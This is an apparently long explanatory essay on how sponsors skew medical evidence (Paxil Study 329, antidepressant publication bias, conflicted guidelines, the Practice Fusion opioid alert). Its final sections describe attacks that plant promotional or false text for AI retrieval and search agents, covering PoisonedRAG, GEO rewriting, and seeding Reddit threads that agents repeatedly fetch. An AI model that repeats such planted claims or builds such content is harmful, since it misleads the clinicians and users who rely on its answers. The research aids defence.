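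SmithKline Beecham's public relations firm dropped its plans for a media campaign because, as one employee wrote, the study "did not really show Paxil was effective in treating adolescent depression". In an August 2001 memo, the company nevertheless told its sales force that the study showed "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety". Regulators had not approved the drug for adolescents, so the company could not use the article to promote it, but it mailed copies to doctors who asked.

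An independent team negotiated access to the patients' records and reanalyzed the trial under its original protocol in *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015), published in the BMJ. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. The 1.6-point difference between paroxetine and placebo was not significant and was well below the protocol's 4-point threshold for a clinically meaningful difference. The team counted 11 patients with suicidal or self-injurious behavior on paroxetine and 2 on placebo, compared with 5 and 1 in the 2001 article.

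Two of the reanalysts had worked as paid experts or witnesses for people suing GSK. This hardly affects the main result, because their efficacy figures matched the company's internal report. The count of suicidal events is more open to argument, because it depends on how one classifies borderline cases and because the team had time to check only a third of the patients' case forms. In response to earlier criticism, GSK said the article reflected its authors' honest views.

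McHenry and Jureidini found 153 articles published by 2008 that commented on whether paroxetine worked in Study 329. Of these, 68 repeated the false claim that it did, and only 31 described the result accurately. A system like Baidu's, which looks for outside support for a page's claims, could count those 68 articles as corroboration even though they all rest on one trial. The journal was still reviewing the paper in spring 2026 and had not retracted it, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

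### What the regulator saw and what doctors saw

Companies seeking US approval for a drug must report their trials to the FDA, including the failures. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues used the agency's files as a complete list of trials. They looked for journal articles on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and compared each article with the FDA's verdict.

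| | FDA verdict: positive | FDA verdict: negative or questionable | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published as positive | 37 | 11 | 48 |
| Published as negative | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Not published | 1 | 22 | 23 |
| Total | 38 | 36 | 74 |

The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials positive, or 51%. Journals published 51 of the trials, of which the FDA had judged 37 positive, or 73%. But 11 articles presented a negative or questionable trial as a success, so 48 of the 51 published trials, or 94%, appeared positive. Leaving trials out and recasting them as successes therefore inflated the share of positive results by about the same amount.

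The drugs still worked on average. Turner said in The Carlat Report's *Understanding antidepressant research* that they beat placebo by an average of 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA data and 0.41 in the journals, so the published effect was inflated by about a third. His team could not tell how much the companies were to blame for the unpublished trials, because journal editors may have rejected some of them.

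Reporting of antidepressant trials has improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four newer antidepressants, most of them approved after rules on registering trials and reporting results took effect. Journals reported 7 of the 15 negative trials accurately, compared with roughly one in ten before, and the exaggeration of the average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05. Individual drugs could still look much better than they should. For example, the FDA had seven trials of vilazodone, two positive and five negative, but journals published only the two positive ones.

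Abstracts can mislead even when the full article is accurate. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* followed 105 antidepressant trials, about half of them negative. Companies and researchers published 77, including 25 of the negative ones. The published articles reported ten of those 25 as positive, and five more had abstracts that concluded the drug worked. A person or an AI system that relied on abstracts would have found 10 negative results among the 77 published trials.

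### Are sponsored trials worse?

The antidepressant studies compare a set of trials with its published record. Other studies compare trials that companies paid for with trials that they did not. A 2012 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, which is known for rigorous summaries of medical evidence, pooled 48 of these studies. According to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, industry-funded research was 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44). This is a relative risk, which compares probabilities directly, unlike the odds ratios in the studies of drug company meals, so if half of independent trials came out positive, about 66% of sponsored ones would.

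A 2017 update included 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials and reached much the same results as earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The link does not appear everywhere. Six of the 11 studies on surgery did not find it.

Defenders of industry research reply that sponsored trials are often well run, and the Cochrane review found no difference between sponsored and independent trials on the standard checks for risk of bias. Companies' success may also have an innocent explanation, since they have little reason to pay for a trial they expect to fail. But the risk-of-bias checks mostly concern how researchers conduct a trial, such as whether they assign patients to treatments at random and keep the assignments hidden. Study 329 was randomized and double-blind, and Le Noury and colleagues found no significant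 discrepancies in its main efficacy data, but its results were distorted when they were written up.

Distortion can also begin before a study does, through the choice of question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an analysis of projects sponsored by food companies. About 40% concerned lack of exercise, and 10% concerned highly processed food. Even if each project were flawless, the research as a whole would steer attention away from the sponsors' products.

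The choice of comparator matters as much. The same article cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another product of the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can show that a drug lowers blood pressure, but not whether another company's drug would have done better or cost less.

The choice of dose can distort the evidence more subtly. In Study 329, adolescents on imipramine took an average of 206 mg a day, while adults in SmithKline Beecham's earlier trials had averaged 140 mg. The higher dose may have made imipramine look more dangerous than it would have at a lower dose, and the memo to the sales force stressed the drug's effects on the heart.

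Finally, a sponsor can choose which results to report. Jureidini and colleagues cite research in which 62% of published trials had primary outcomes that differed from those in their protocols. A reader who has only the article can't see the difference.

### How a few bad trials tip a summary

A meta-analysis pools the results of many trials into one estimate, and guideline panels give such estimates a lot of weight. Pooling averages out chance errors but does not remove a bias that several trials share, and a few fraudulent trials can change the conclusion.

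This concern arose with hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid that hospitals gave by drip to restore blood volume. Joachim Boldt, a German anesthesiologist, published many studies of it before investigators exposed his misconduct. *Reporting bias in trials of volume resuscitation with hydroxyethyl starch* describes how his fraud affected the dispute over whether starch was safe. Large independent trials were less reassuring. *Starch Wars* recounts that a Scandinavian trial of 798 patients found more deaths and more need for dialysis or similar treatment with starch than with a simple salt solution. A trial of 7,000 patients in Australia and New Zealand also found more need for such treatment with starch, but no difference in deaths.

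The arithmetic shows how little bad data it takes. A basic meta-analysis averages the logarithms of the trials' relative risks and gives each trial a weight of one over its squared standard error, so precise trials count for more:

pooled ln(RR) = Σ wᵢ ln(RRᵢ) ÷ Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 ÷ SEᵢ²

Take made-up figures for a fluid that really does raise the risk of death by 10%, and add a handful of small fabricated trials in which it appears to save lives:

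| | Relative risk of death | 95% confidence interval | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound trials | 1.10 | 1.01 to 1.20 | 95.4% |
| Fabricated trials | 0.70 | 0.47 to 1.04 | 4.6% |
| All trials together | 1.08 | 0.99 to 1.17 | 100% |

The estimate hardly changes, but the confidence interval now includes 1, the value that indicates no effect. A panel that goes by statistical significance would therefore consider the danger proven only if it excluded the fabricated trials.

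The usual remedy is to rerun the analysis without the suspect trials. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set out to test in a similar way how far older trials with known data problems had influenced the estimates for adolescents. But a reviewer has to know which trials to suspect, and selective reporting is harder to spot than a well-known fraud. The article on reporting bias in starch research describes a trial of 174 patients with sepsis that some clinicians relied on to defend starch, although the published version had left out some of the outcomes.

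Kopitkó, Fülöp and colleagues (2023) make a similar complaint about critics of starch in *A Critical Reassessment of the Kidney Risk Caused by Tetrastarch Products*. They object that the meta-analyses linking newer starches to kidney injury relied partly on unpublished data and on studies available only as abstracts. Including unpublished trials is the obvious way to correct for selective publication, but readers can't easily check the results.

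## How sponsored guidelines and paid software alerts spread a preference

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations that an expert panel draws from published studies, usually for a medical society or a government agency. It has more influence than any single study because so many people use it. Guidelines shape doctors' decisions and the standards for judging their care, and they can affect what insurers cover, according to *Pharmaceutical Payments to Authors of Dermatology Guidelines After Publication* (Sivesind, Szeto and colleagues, 2022). Software companies build guidelines into medical records systems, and an AI system that receives the four-drug question may well search for a guideline first. By persuading a panel of twenty people, a company may avoid having to persuade thousands of doctors.

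The maker of drug C could try to influence a guideline at several points without making a false statement. It could pay panel members for research, consulting or talks. It could help fund the society that issues the guideline, as ten industry sponsors did for the Canadian Diabetes Association's 2008 guidelines. It could encourage the panel to ask whether drug C lowers blood pressure instead of whether it does so better than drug A, which would make the unfavorable trial irrelevant. After the panel finishes, the company could pay to publicize the guideline.

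### Xigris and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2001 the FDA approved Eli Lilly's drug Xigris for it, based mainly on one randomized trial, according to Health Care Renewal's *The Latest Stealth Marketing Story* (2006). The agency's outside advisers had split evenly on whether to approve it. A treatment cost $6,800, the Sun Journal reported, and the drug raised the risk of serious bleeding.

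Sales fell far short of expectations. *Surviving sepsis* (Eichacker, Natanson and Danner, 2006) criticized Lilly's response. Eichacker was one of the advisers who had voted against approval. Danner told a reporter that Lilly hired a public relations firm, which came up with the message that the drug's high cost was forcing doctors to ration it (KPBS, *Lilly Promoted Drug Under False Pretenses*, 2006). Lilly also gave $1.8 million to a group of physicians and bioethicists to form a task force on rationing in intensive care, according to a passage Rampton quoted on PR Watch.

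A group of physicians, many with financial ties to Lilly, then founded the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, and Lilly provided most of the money. The campaign's first task was to write treatment guidelines, which appeared in 2004 and urged doctors to give Xigris to very ill patients at risk of dying. At least 11 medical groups endorsed the guidelines, but the Infectious Diseases Society of America did not.

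Lilly replied that it had funded the initiative but played no part in the content, and that the campaign had worked independently, according to the trade magazine MM+M. Even if that is true, much of the criticism could still hold, because a company can influence a guideline by choosing which experts and subject to fund. It is less clear how much the guidelines helped Lilly. Sales of Xigris in the first half of 2006 were $98 million, down 16% from a year earlier, though they might have fallen further without the campaign. Lilly withdrew the drug worldwide in 2011, after a new trial found that it did not improve survival.

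In 2019 the World Health Organization withdrew two guidance documents on opioids after two members of the US Congress accused Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, of influencing the documents.

### How common ties are, and whether they matter

In 2002, Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues surveyed the people who wrote 44 guidelines. The response rate was low, so the percentages are approximate. Of those who replied, 87% had ties to the drug industry, and 59% had ties to companies whose drugs the guideline considered. Those with ties dealt with an average of 10.5 companies each, and only one of the 44 guidelines reported a potential conflict, according to California Healthline's *Medical Guidelines Often Written by MDs with Drug Company Ties*. Just 7% thought these ties affected their own recommendations, while 19% thought they affected their co-authors', according to Relias Media's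 *Link between physicians and drug companies*. Surveys of doctors who accept meals and gifts show the same pattern.

Later studies checked for ties instead of relying on what authors said. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (2013) found conflicts for 53% of 254 authors of Danish guidelines, but only one of the 45 guidelines disclosed any. In the United States, Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues (2023), in *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors*, looked up 149 authors of eye-care guidelines who had declared no financial ties. The Open Payments database listed industry payments to 81 of them, though some payments may have been as small as the price of a lunch.

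It is harder to show that financial ties change what guidelines recommend. *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies that compared documents by authors with and without financial conflicts. According to the NHS's *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, documents by authors with conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favor the drug or device (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44) across guidelines, advisory reports, opinion pieces and review articles.

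*How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* also gives an estimate of 1.26 for guidelines alone, but with an interval from 0.93 to 1.69. If half of all panels without conflicts recommend a certain kind of drug, the estimate implies that 63% of panels with conflicts would, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 85%. Nejstgaard and colleagues also warn of confounding, since companies may pay experts who already favor their drugs.

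### Can panels do without conflicted experts?

Guideline organizations often reply that a ban on ties would leave panels without expertise, because the people who know a drug best ran its trials, usually with company money. This is partly true, particularly for rare diseases, but a panel can consult these experts without letting them vote.

Two US heart associations have adopted a version of that compromise. No more than half of a guideline's authors may have financial conflicts, and those who do may not vote on products from the companies involved. *Industry relationships among authors of U.S. Clinical Practice Guidelines in cardiology* found that about 40% of the authors on each guideline from 2014 to 2020 had received industry payments, and concluded that the associations appear to be meeting their goals. Cardiology, at least, therefore has enough experts without industry payments to fill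 most of a panel. Fewer than a tenth of the authors received over 80% of the money, which suggests that excluding a few highly paid people would remove most of it. These figures don't show whether the rules changed any recommendations.

Other organizations have broken their own rules. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2016) identified 41 organizations that required most panel members to be free of conflicts of interest. Of these, 25 had issued a guideline in which most members disclosed financial ties to industry.

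### The Practice Fusion alert

A doctor has to remember a guideline, or look it up, before it can affect a prescription. *Clinical decision support* software removes that step by applying rules to a patient's record and prompting the doctor during the visit, for example about a dangerous combination of drugs. *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* (Prictor, 2022) reports substantial evidence that such software generally improves care, so doctors have good reason to pay attention to it.

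Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave its electronic records software free to tens of thousands of US health care providers. It earned part of its income from drug companies, which paid it to create alerts. (OpenEvidence is also free and carries advertising.) In January 2020 Practice Fusion admitted that it had taken a kickback from an opioid maker for one of these alerts (U.S. Department of Justice, *Statement of Facts*, 2020). The department later named the opioid maker as Purdue in *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*.

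The two companies first discussed a tool to help doctors identify patients at risk of abusing opioids. They dropped that idea and developed an alert to sell more extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly and carry a greater risk of overdose. Practice Fusion's sales pitch in March 2015 proposed targeting patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which earned Purdue less. Its staff estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in revenue. One employee told colleagues to keep the return on investment out of the written proposal, adding, "We'll walk the client through the ROI." The plan included a study, partly to make the deal look like a legitimate medical project.

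Purdue agreed in March 2016 to pay $959,700, which came from the marketing budgets of its three opioid brands. The contract said the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of any Purdue product. Two weeks later, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It recommended other treatments over opioids, and recommended that doctors who did start an opioid begin with an immediate-release one. Employees at both companies who were designing the alert read the guideline but did not incorporate its recommendations.

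The program went live on July 6, 2016, and led the doctor through three steps:

1. An alert encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from zero to ten.
2. If the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, an alert suggested a questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient.
3. If the patient had reported a score of four or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire, an alert told the doctor to create a follow-up plan and offered a drop-down menu of treatments.

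The menu included physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)", all with equal prominence. The companies took most of the list from a medical journal article about preventing opioid misuse. They added opioids and left out the article's advice on screening patients for addiction. Extended-release opioids therefore appeared as an option for patients whose pain was not severe and for those who had never taken an opioid.

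The menu did not mention Purdue or its products, and a doctor who checked each item would have found that it was a real treatment. The bias was in what the companies chose to prompt, list and omit. Purdue did not need to be named because, as it told Practice Fusion, it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids. The page about drug C could similarly promote a whole class of drugs in which C is the best seller.

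By the end of November 2016, the alerts had appeared in 21 million patient visits and reached 97,000 providers. Practice Fusion told Purdue at a December meeting that doctors were shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. In its figures, only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain afterward, the lowest share for any treatment it compared, though patients with the most stubborn pain may have been the most likely to get these drugs. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the program, but it continued. By the time it ended in spring 2019, the alerts had fired more than 230 million times.

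### How much prescribing changed

Practice Fusion admitted that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. This is weak evidence of the alerts' effect, because the software directed some of them at patients in pain, whose doctors would have prescribed more painkillers anyway. In criminal charges filed alongside the admission, the U.S. Department of Justice attributed tens of thousands of extra prescriptions to the alerts, but the admitted facts do not include that number. Even 100,000 extra prescriptions would amount to one for every 2,300 alerts. A response rate that low can still matter when the vendor decides who sees the message and can repeat it at every visit.

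The two companies presented the program more favorably in public. According to the charges, they reported on a poster that the share of care plans listing opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. They did not analyze the opioids doctors actually prescribed or reveal that the program was meant to increase sales.

Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, made a better comparison. They took 5,401 physicians who had adopted Practice Fusion's software before the alert existed and compared them with physicians in the same areas and specialties who used other software. These are the average numbers of Medicare claims for long-acting opioids per physician per year:

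| | Before the alert (2013–2015) | During the alert (2016–2018) | After its removal (2019–2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion users | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Comparison physicians | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Prescribing fell in both groups as opioid rules tightened, but it fell less among Practice Fusion users. After adjusting for differences between the physicians and their patients, Li and Zhou estimate that the alert raised long-acting opioid claims by 5.9% while it was running, or about 0.8 claims per physician each year. Claims for short-acting opioids did not change significantly, so it is less likely that these physicians simply preferred opioids in general.

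After Practice Fusion removed the alert, the estimated gap grew to 11.6%. Li and Zhou think the physicians had formed a habit. The gap persisted among physicians who moved to another city and so mostly saw new patients, although that estimate was imprecise. The gap was smaller in states where the Practice Fusion settlement attracted more attention, but stricter state opioid rules did not meaningfully reduce it.

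Habit is a plausible explanation, but it is somewhat suspicious that the effect doubled after its cause had gone. The two groups might have been drifting apart for another reason, such as differences in how quickly their practices responded to the opioid crisis. Li and Zhou found that their results remained statistically significant at the 5% level if the year-to-year drift after 2016 was no more than three-quarters of the largest change between the groups before then. The immediate effect therefore seems fairly well supported, and the lasting one less so.

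### The penalty

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Just over $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, including unrelated allegations that the company had deceived the government to get its software certified. The case was the first criminal one against an electronic health records vendor. Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to conspiring with Practice Fusion and to other crimes.

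The civil settlement also covered alleged kickbacks for thirteen other sponsored alerts. The government said drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind the alerts and the criteria that triggered them, and had sometimes drafted the wording. Practice Fusion did not admit these claims, and no court ruled on them.

Doctors were unlikely to discover any of this from the alerts. Practice Fusion did not disclose the opioid scheme even after prosecutors formally demanded documents about Purdue, according to its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. Prictor could not establish how the scheme was discovered, but notes that whistleblowers started at least two of four similar cases against medical software companies. She argues that light regulation leaves individual clinicians to spot bad recommendations, and proposes that drug companies publicly disclose their payments to software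 vendors.

The US agreement required Practice Fusion to hire an independent organization to approve every sponsored alert before release. That organization resigned. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022), prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had denied the organization adequate access to information and witnesses, and had then failed to replace it. The company denied breaking the agreement, but paid a $200,000 fine and accepted an eleven-week extension of its terms.

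## How seeded pages get retrieved and cited

Practice Fusion chose which doctors saw its alert, so Purdue did not have to worry about reaching them. The maker of drug C cannot make an AI system read its page, so the page must be retrieved (exposure) and then used (uptake). Most early research on seeded content examined only uptake, in settings where exposure was easy or certain.

### Wording that raises visibility

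*Generative engine optimization* (GEO) means writing and placing content so that AI-generated answers mention or cite it. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *GEO* and tested nine ways of rewriting a web page, such as adding statistics or simplifying the language. For each question, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results, rewrote one of the five, and measured how much of the answer cited that page.

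The main score counts the words in sentences that cite a page, giving less weight to later sentences. The scores of the five pages add up to 100. An unmodified page scored 19.3. Adding quotations raised the score 41%, to 27.2, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old trick for search engines, lowered it to 17.7.

In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a review of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) objects that people often quote the figure of "up to 40%" as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The experiment behind the figure could not support that promise because the model always received the rewritten page as one of five. A follow-up test on the commercial service Perplexity had the same limitation because the researchers uploaded the pages as files.

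Later tests found smaller gains even when retrieval was guaranteed. Martinez reports that one of them, C-SEO Bench, tested 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject area and found a significant improvement in only three. Moving a page higher in the model's context had more effect than most rewrites. Rewriting can also shift visibility from one page to another. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the fifth-ranked page gained 115% in visibility and the top-ranked page lost 30%.

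### A few planted texts among millions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted false texts in a closed collection. Their system converted the question and each text into an embedding, here a single list of numbers for the whole passage, and fetched the five texts whose embeddings best matched the question's. A planted text therefore had to resemble the question closely enough for the system to fetch it (the *retrieval condition*) and lead the model to give the false answer when the text was in its context (the *generation condition*). The researchers built each text from two parts, one for each condition.

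They planted five texts per question among 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and Google's PaLM 2 model gave the chosen false answer to 97% of the questions. Texts with only one of the two parts did worse:

| What the planted texts contained | Planted share of the five retrieved texts | Questions answered falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 100% | 3% |
| Only the false claim | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

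The two conditions appear to overlap (middle row), since a false passage on the right subject already somewhat resembles the question. On a second set of questions, which require combining facts from several articles, the false claim alone was enough almost every time.

The 97% figure is less alarming than it looks because the system fetched five texts and the researchers had planted five, leaving the model almost no genuine text to compare them with. The researchers also knew the exact question in advance and could add whatever they liked to the collection. Zou and colleagues argue that adding texts this way is realistic for collections built from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, or from the web. An outsider would find it much harder to add a document to a hospital's private library. Anyone can publish a page on the open web, but a search engine may not return it.

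Researchers left retrieval out because, if the search results change between two runs, it is hard to tell whether a new answer came from the rewritten page or from the pages around it. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes fixed search results as the standard method in GEO research, and Wu, Mao and colleagues (2026) froze them for this reason in *From Experience to Skill*. But fixing the results amounts to setting P(exposure) to 1 in the formula for influence.

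### Rewritten pages in a full search

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) included the missing steps in *SAGEO Arena*. They collected 171,003 web pages and 2,700 questions, and built a system that searches the collection, reranks the results with a second model, and passes the top ten to a third model to write the answer. For each question, they picked one of the top ten pages at random, rewrote it without reference to the question, returned it to the collection and searched again.

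| | In the first 20 search results | In the top ten after reranking | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Main text rewritten (average of ten methods) | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Main text rewritten by AutoGEO | 37% | 58% | 39% |
| Titles, headings and other structural fields rewritten (average of ten methods) | 71% | 83% | 52% |
| Text and fields rewritten for each stage of the search | 75% | 80% | 58% |

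(The reranker considers more than 20 results, so a page can miss the first 20 and still reach the top ten.)

Rewriting the main text, which most GEO research recommends, made pages slightly less likely to be cited. AutoGEO, a program that learns which kinds of page a model prefers and rewrites others to match, did worst. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) had reported that it improved visibility by an average of 36% when the model always received the same five documents. In the full search, AutoGEO's long rewrites diluted the words that people search for. Other methods replaced common words with rare ones, such as "somnolence" for "sleeping", so fewer searches matched.

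Some of these losses come from the design of the test. Kim and colleagues chose every original page from the top ten, so a page could only keep its place or lose it, and almost any change to the page might have led to some lost places. Most seeded pages would start outside the top ten, and the test can't show whether rewriting would help them get in. The losses also depended on the search method. When Kim and colleagues switched from matching words to matching embeddings, the rewritten pages lost only 2% of their places in the first 20 instead of 9%.

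The last row of the table shows that wording can still help. Kim and colleagues put key names and numbers in the titles and headings, which the search engine relies on, and a clear, self-contained claim at the start of the main text, which the answering model mostly cites. This modestly raised the citation rate of a page that was already doing well, from 50% to 58%.

A newcomer faces a much harder task. Martinez cites a study of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognized 99.4% of the products when asked about them by name, but mentioned them in only 3.3% of its answers to general questions where they might have been relevant.

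### The same editable pages

In a study first released in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech looked for pages that deep-research agents already retrieve and that ordinary users can write or edit, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles (*user-generated content*). If an agent regularly fetches a particular Reddit thread, an interested party only has to add a comment to it instead of trying to get a new page retrieved.

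They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which builds a branching map of a subject and searches for more on each branch. The topics included canceling Xfinity internet service, dating apps for divorced men over 50, Mexican food near Austin, and which cryptocurrency to buy. To find out whether an agent kept returning to the same pages, they defined a page's *recurrence* within a topic:

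recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieved the page ÷ all questions on the topic

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions about whether a Roomba or a Dyson vacuum cleaner was better, which gives that video a recurrence of 1.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 28.4 | 5.9 |
| Share that was user-generated | 16.7% | 18.7% | 23.4% |
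| Reddit's share of the user-generated pages | 70.7% | 66.1% | 53.7% |
| User-generated pages retrieved for at least two questions on a topic | 54 | 163 | 40 |

Each system had at least one such repeat page in 10 or more of the 11 topics. Of the 181 pages that Co-STORM or STORM returned to, 37 were repeat pages for both, so a single comment on one of those pages could reach users of both systems.

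Two questions is a low threshold, however, and the questions on each topic were very similar. Zhang and colleagues wrote one to three starting questions per topic and had a language model rephrase each of them ten times, so it is not very surprising that ten ways of asking how to cancel Xfinity lead to the same thread. The result does show that an interested party doesn't need to guess the user's exact words, whereas the attack in *PoisonedRAG* required this. It is weaker evidence that one page can influence answers to many different questions.

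### From one altered page to the report

Zhang and colleagues wrote software that sat between the agent and the search engine, and did not post anything online. The software added about 13 words promoting an invented product to a chosen page's search snippet, but only when the search returned that page. For each system and topic, they chose the user-generated page that had come up most often in earlier runs.

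| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: runs in which the agent received the altered snippet | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Reports that cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Reports that mentioned the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Uptake: mentions as a share of exposed runs | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, so just under a third of its reports mentioned a product that does not exist. (The study's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text. In the results tables, those figures are the uptake rates in the last row.)

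Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it received it but named the product only about half the time, presumably because the rest of the snippet was useful on its own. Counting only citations would have made the success rate look about twice as high as it was.

Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised the share of reports that mentioned the product to 40.9% for Co-STORM, 45.8% for STORM and 32.8% for OmniThink. Most of STORM's improvement came from higher exposure, which rose to 87.5%.

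The researchers later ran a harder test on Co-STORM, using 460 questions adapted from online communities that discuss supplements and other compounds, most of which US regulators have not approved. The planted text promoted a compound that does not exist. Co-STORM received it in 99 runs and mentioned the compound in 46 of its reports:

99 ÷ 460 = 21.5% exposure

46 ÷ 99 = 46.5% uptake

0.215 × 0.465 = 0.10

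A tenth of the reports therefore mentioned the fake compound, compared with almost a third in the first test. Uptake barely changed between the tests, while exposure fell by about two-thirds. The supplement questions came from real people and were much more varied, so no single page came up as often. This comparison is probably the study's best evidence that exposure is harder to achieve than uptake.

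Longer pages did not protect the agents much. In another test, the systems received whole Reddit threads from an archive, up to three of which ended with about 130 words of planted promotion. This text made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, but uptake was still 52.5% for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink.

### Why some systems and topics resisted better

The three systems used the same search engine and language model, so the differences in uptake must come largely from how they handle retrieved text before writing the report. Co-STORM adds every snippet it retrieves to its store of findings. STORM's simulated researchers hold several conversations about the subject, and the planted text doesn't appear in some of them.

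OmniThink splits retrieved text into passages of roughly 1,000 characters and compares their embeddings with each section of the planned report. It gives only the three most similar passages to the model that writes the section. Zhang and colleagues attribute OmniThink's lower uptake to this step. The explanation is plausible, particularly since planted words made up 3.1% of the text OmniThink retrieved and only 0.1% of the text Co-STORM retrieved. But the systems differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of this step.

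Selecting passages by similarity also favors relevant ones, whether or not they are true. Zou and colleagues got their false texts retrieved by exploiting the same kind of comparison. Someone who knew how OmniThink worked could write a passage to match a likely section of the report. Even without tailoring, OmniThink cited an altered page in 76% of exposed runs when it received full threads.

Uptake varied at least as much between topics. When the question was about alternatives to AAA, a US motoring club, an invented roadside service appeared in 67% of Co-STORM's exposed reports, 100% of STORM's and 45% of OmniThink's. For an invented cryptocurrency, the figures were 30%, 0% and 22%. (With only 11 to 33 questions per topic, these percentages are rough.)

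Zhang and colleagues suggest that a new roadside company blends easily into a discussion of AAA, while the model is more likely to reject an unknown coin. This may explain Co-STORM's results, since it cited the altered page in every exposed run but usually left the coin out. The explanation fits OmniThink less well, which cited the altered page in only 22% of exposed runs on cryptocurrency, the same rate at which it mentioned the coin. The planted text seems to have dropped out of OmniThink's process before the model had much chance to reject it.

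The form of the question probably matters as well. The vacuum cleaner questions asked which of two named products was better, so there was little reason to mention a third. On these questions, Co-STORM mentioned the invented product in 14% of exposed runs and STORM in 18%.

Topic affects exposure too. For questions about weight-loss supplements, Co-STORM and OmniThink had no repeat user-generated pages and STORM had one, apparently because health authorities and similar sites dominated the results. Reddit threads came up more often for the 460 questions about obscure compounds, which have little authoritative evidence behind them. A question about four standard blood-pressure drugs is likely to resemble the weight-loss questions, since official sources cover these drugs well. A Reddit comment praising drug C would then seldom reach the doctor's AI system, and the company would have more reason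 to target journals and guidelines.

### What the simulation cannot show

Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on the deep-research products of OpenAI and Google. The searches run on those companies' servers, so the researchers could not alter the results in transit, and they considered posting false claims on the real web unethical. They could only count citations in the finished reports. User-generated pages accounted for 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research, and 102 of these pages recurred within a topic. OpenAI's product cited three such pages in 176 reports, or 0.4% of its citations. It might avoid Reddit, or it might retrieve Reddit threads and then cite something else.

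The simulation also favored the attacker in several ways. The planted words always appeared in the snippet, whereas a real search engine picks a couple of dozen words from a thread that may contain thousands, and it might never pick a new comment. Moderators had no chance to delete the text. The researchers chose each target page by watching the agents answer the same questions, which an outsider can do with open software but not with a closed product. But the full-thread test placed the text at the end of the page, where some systems are least likely to process it, and a real attacker could try to get a comment voted to the top. All three systems ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so current models could have a different uptake rate.

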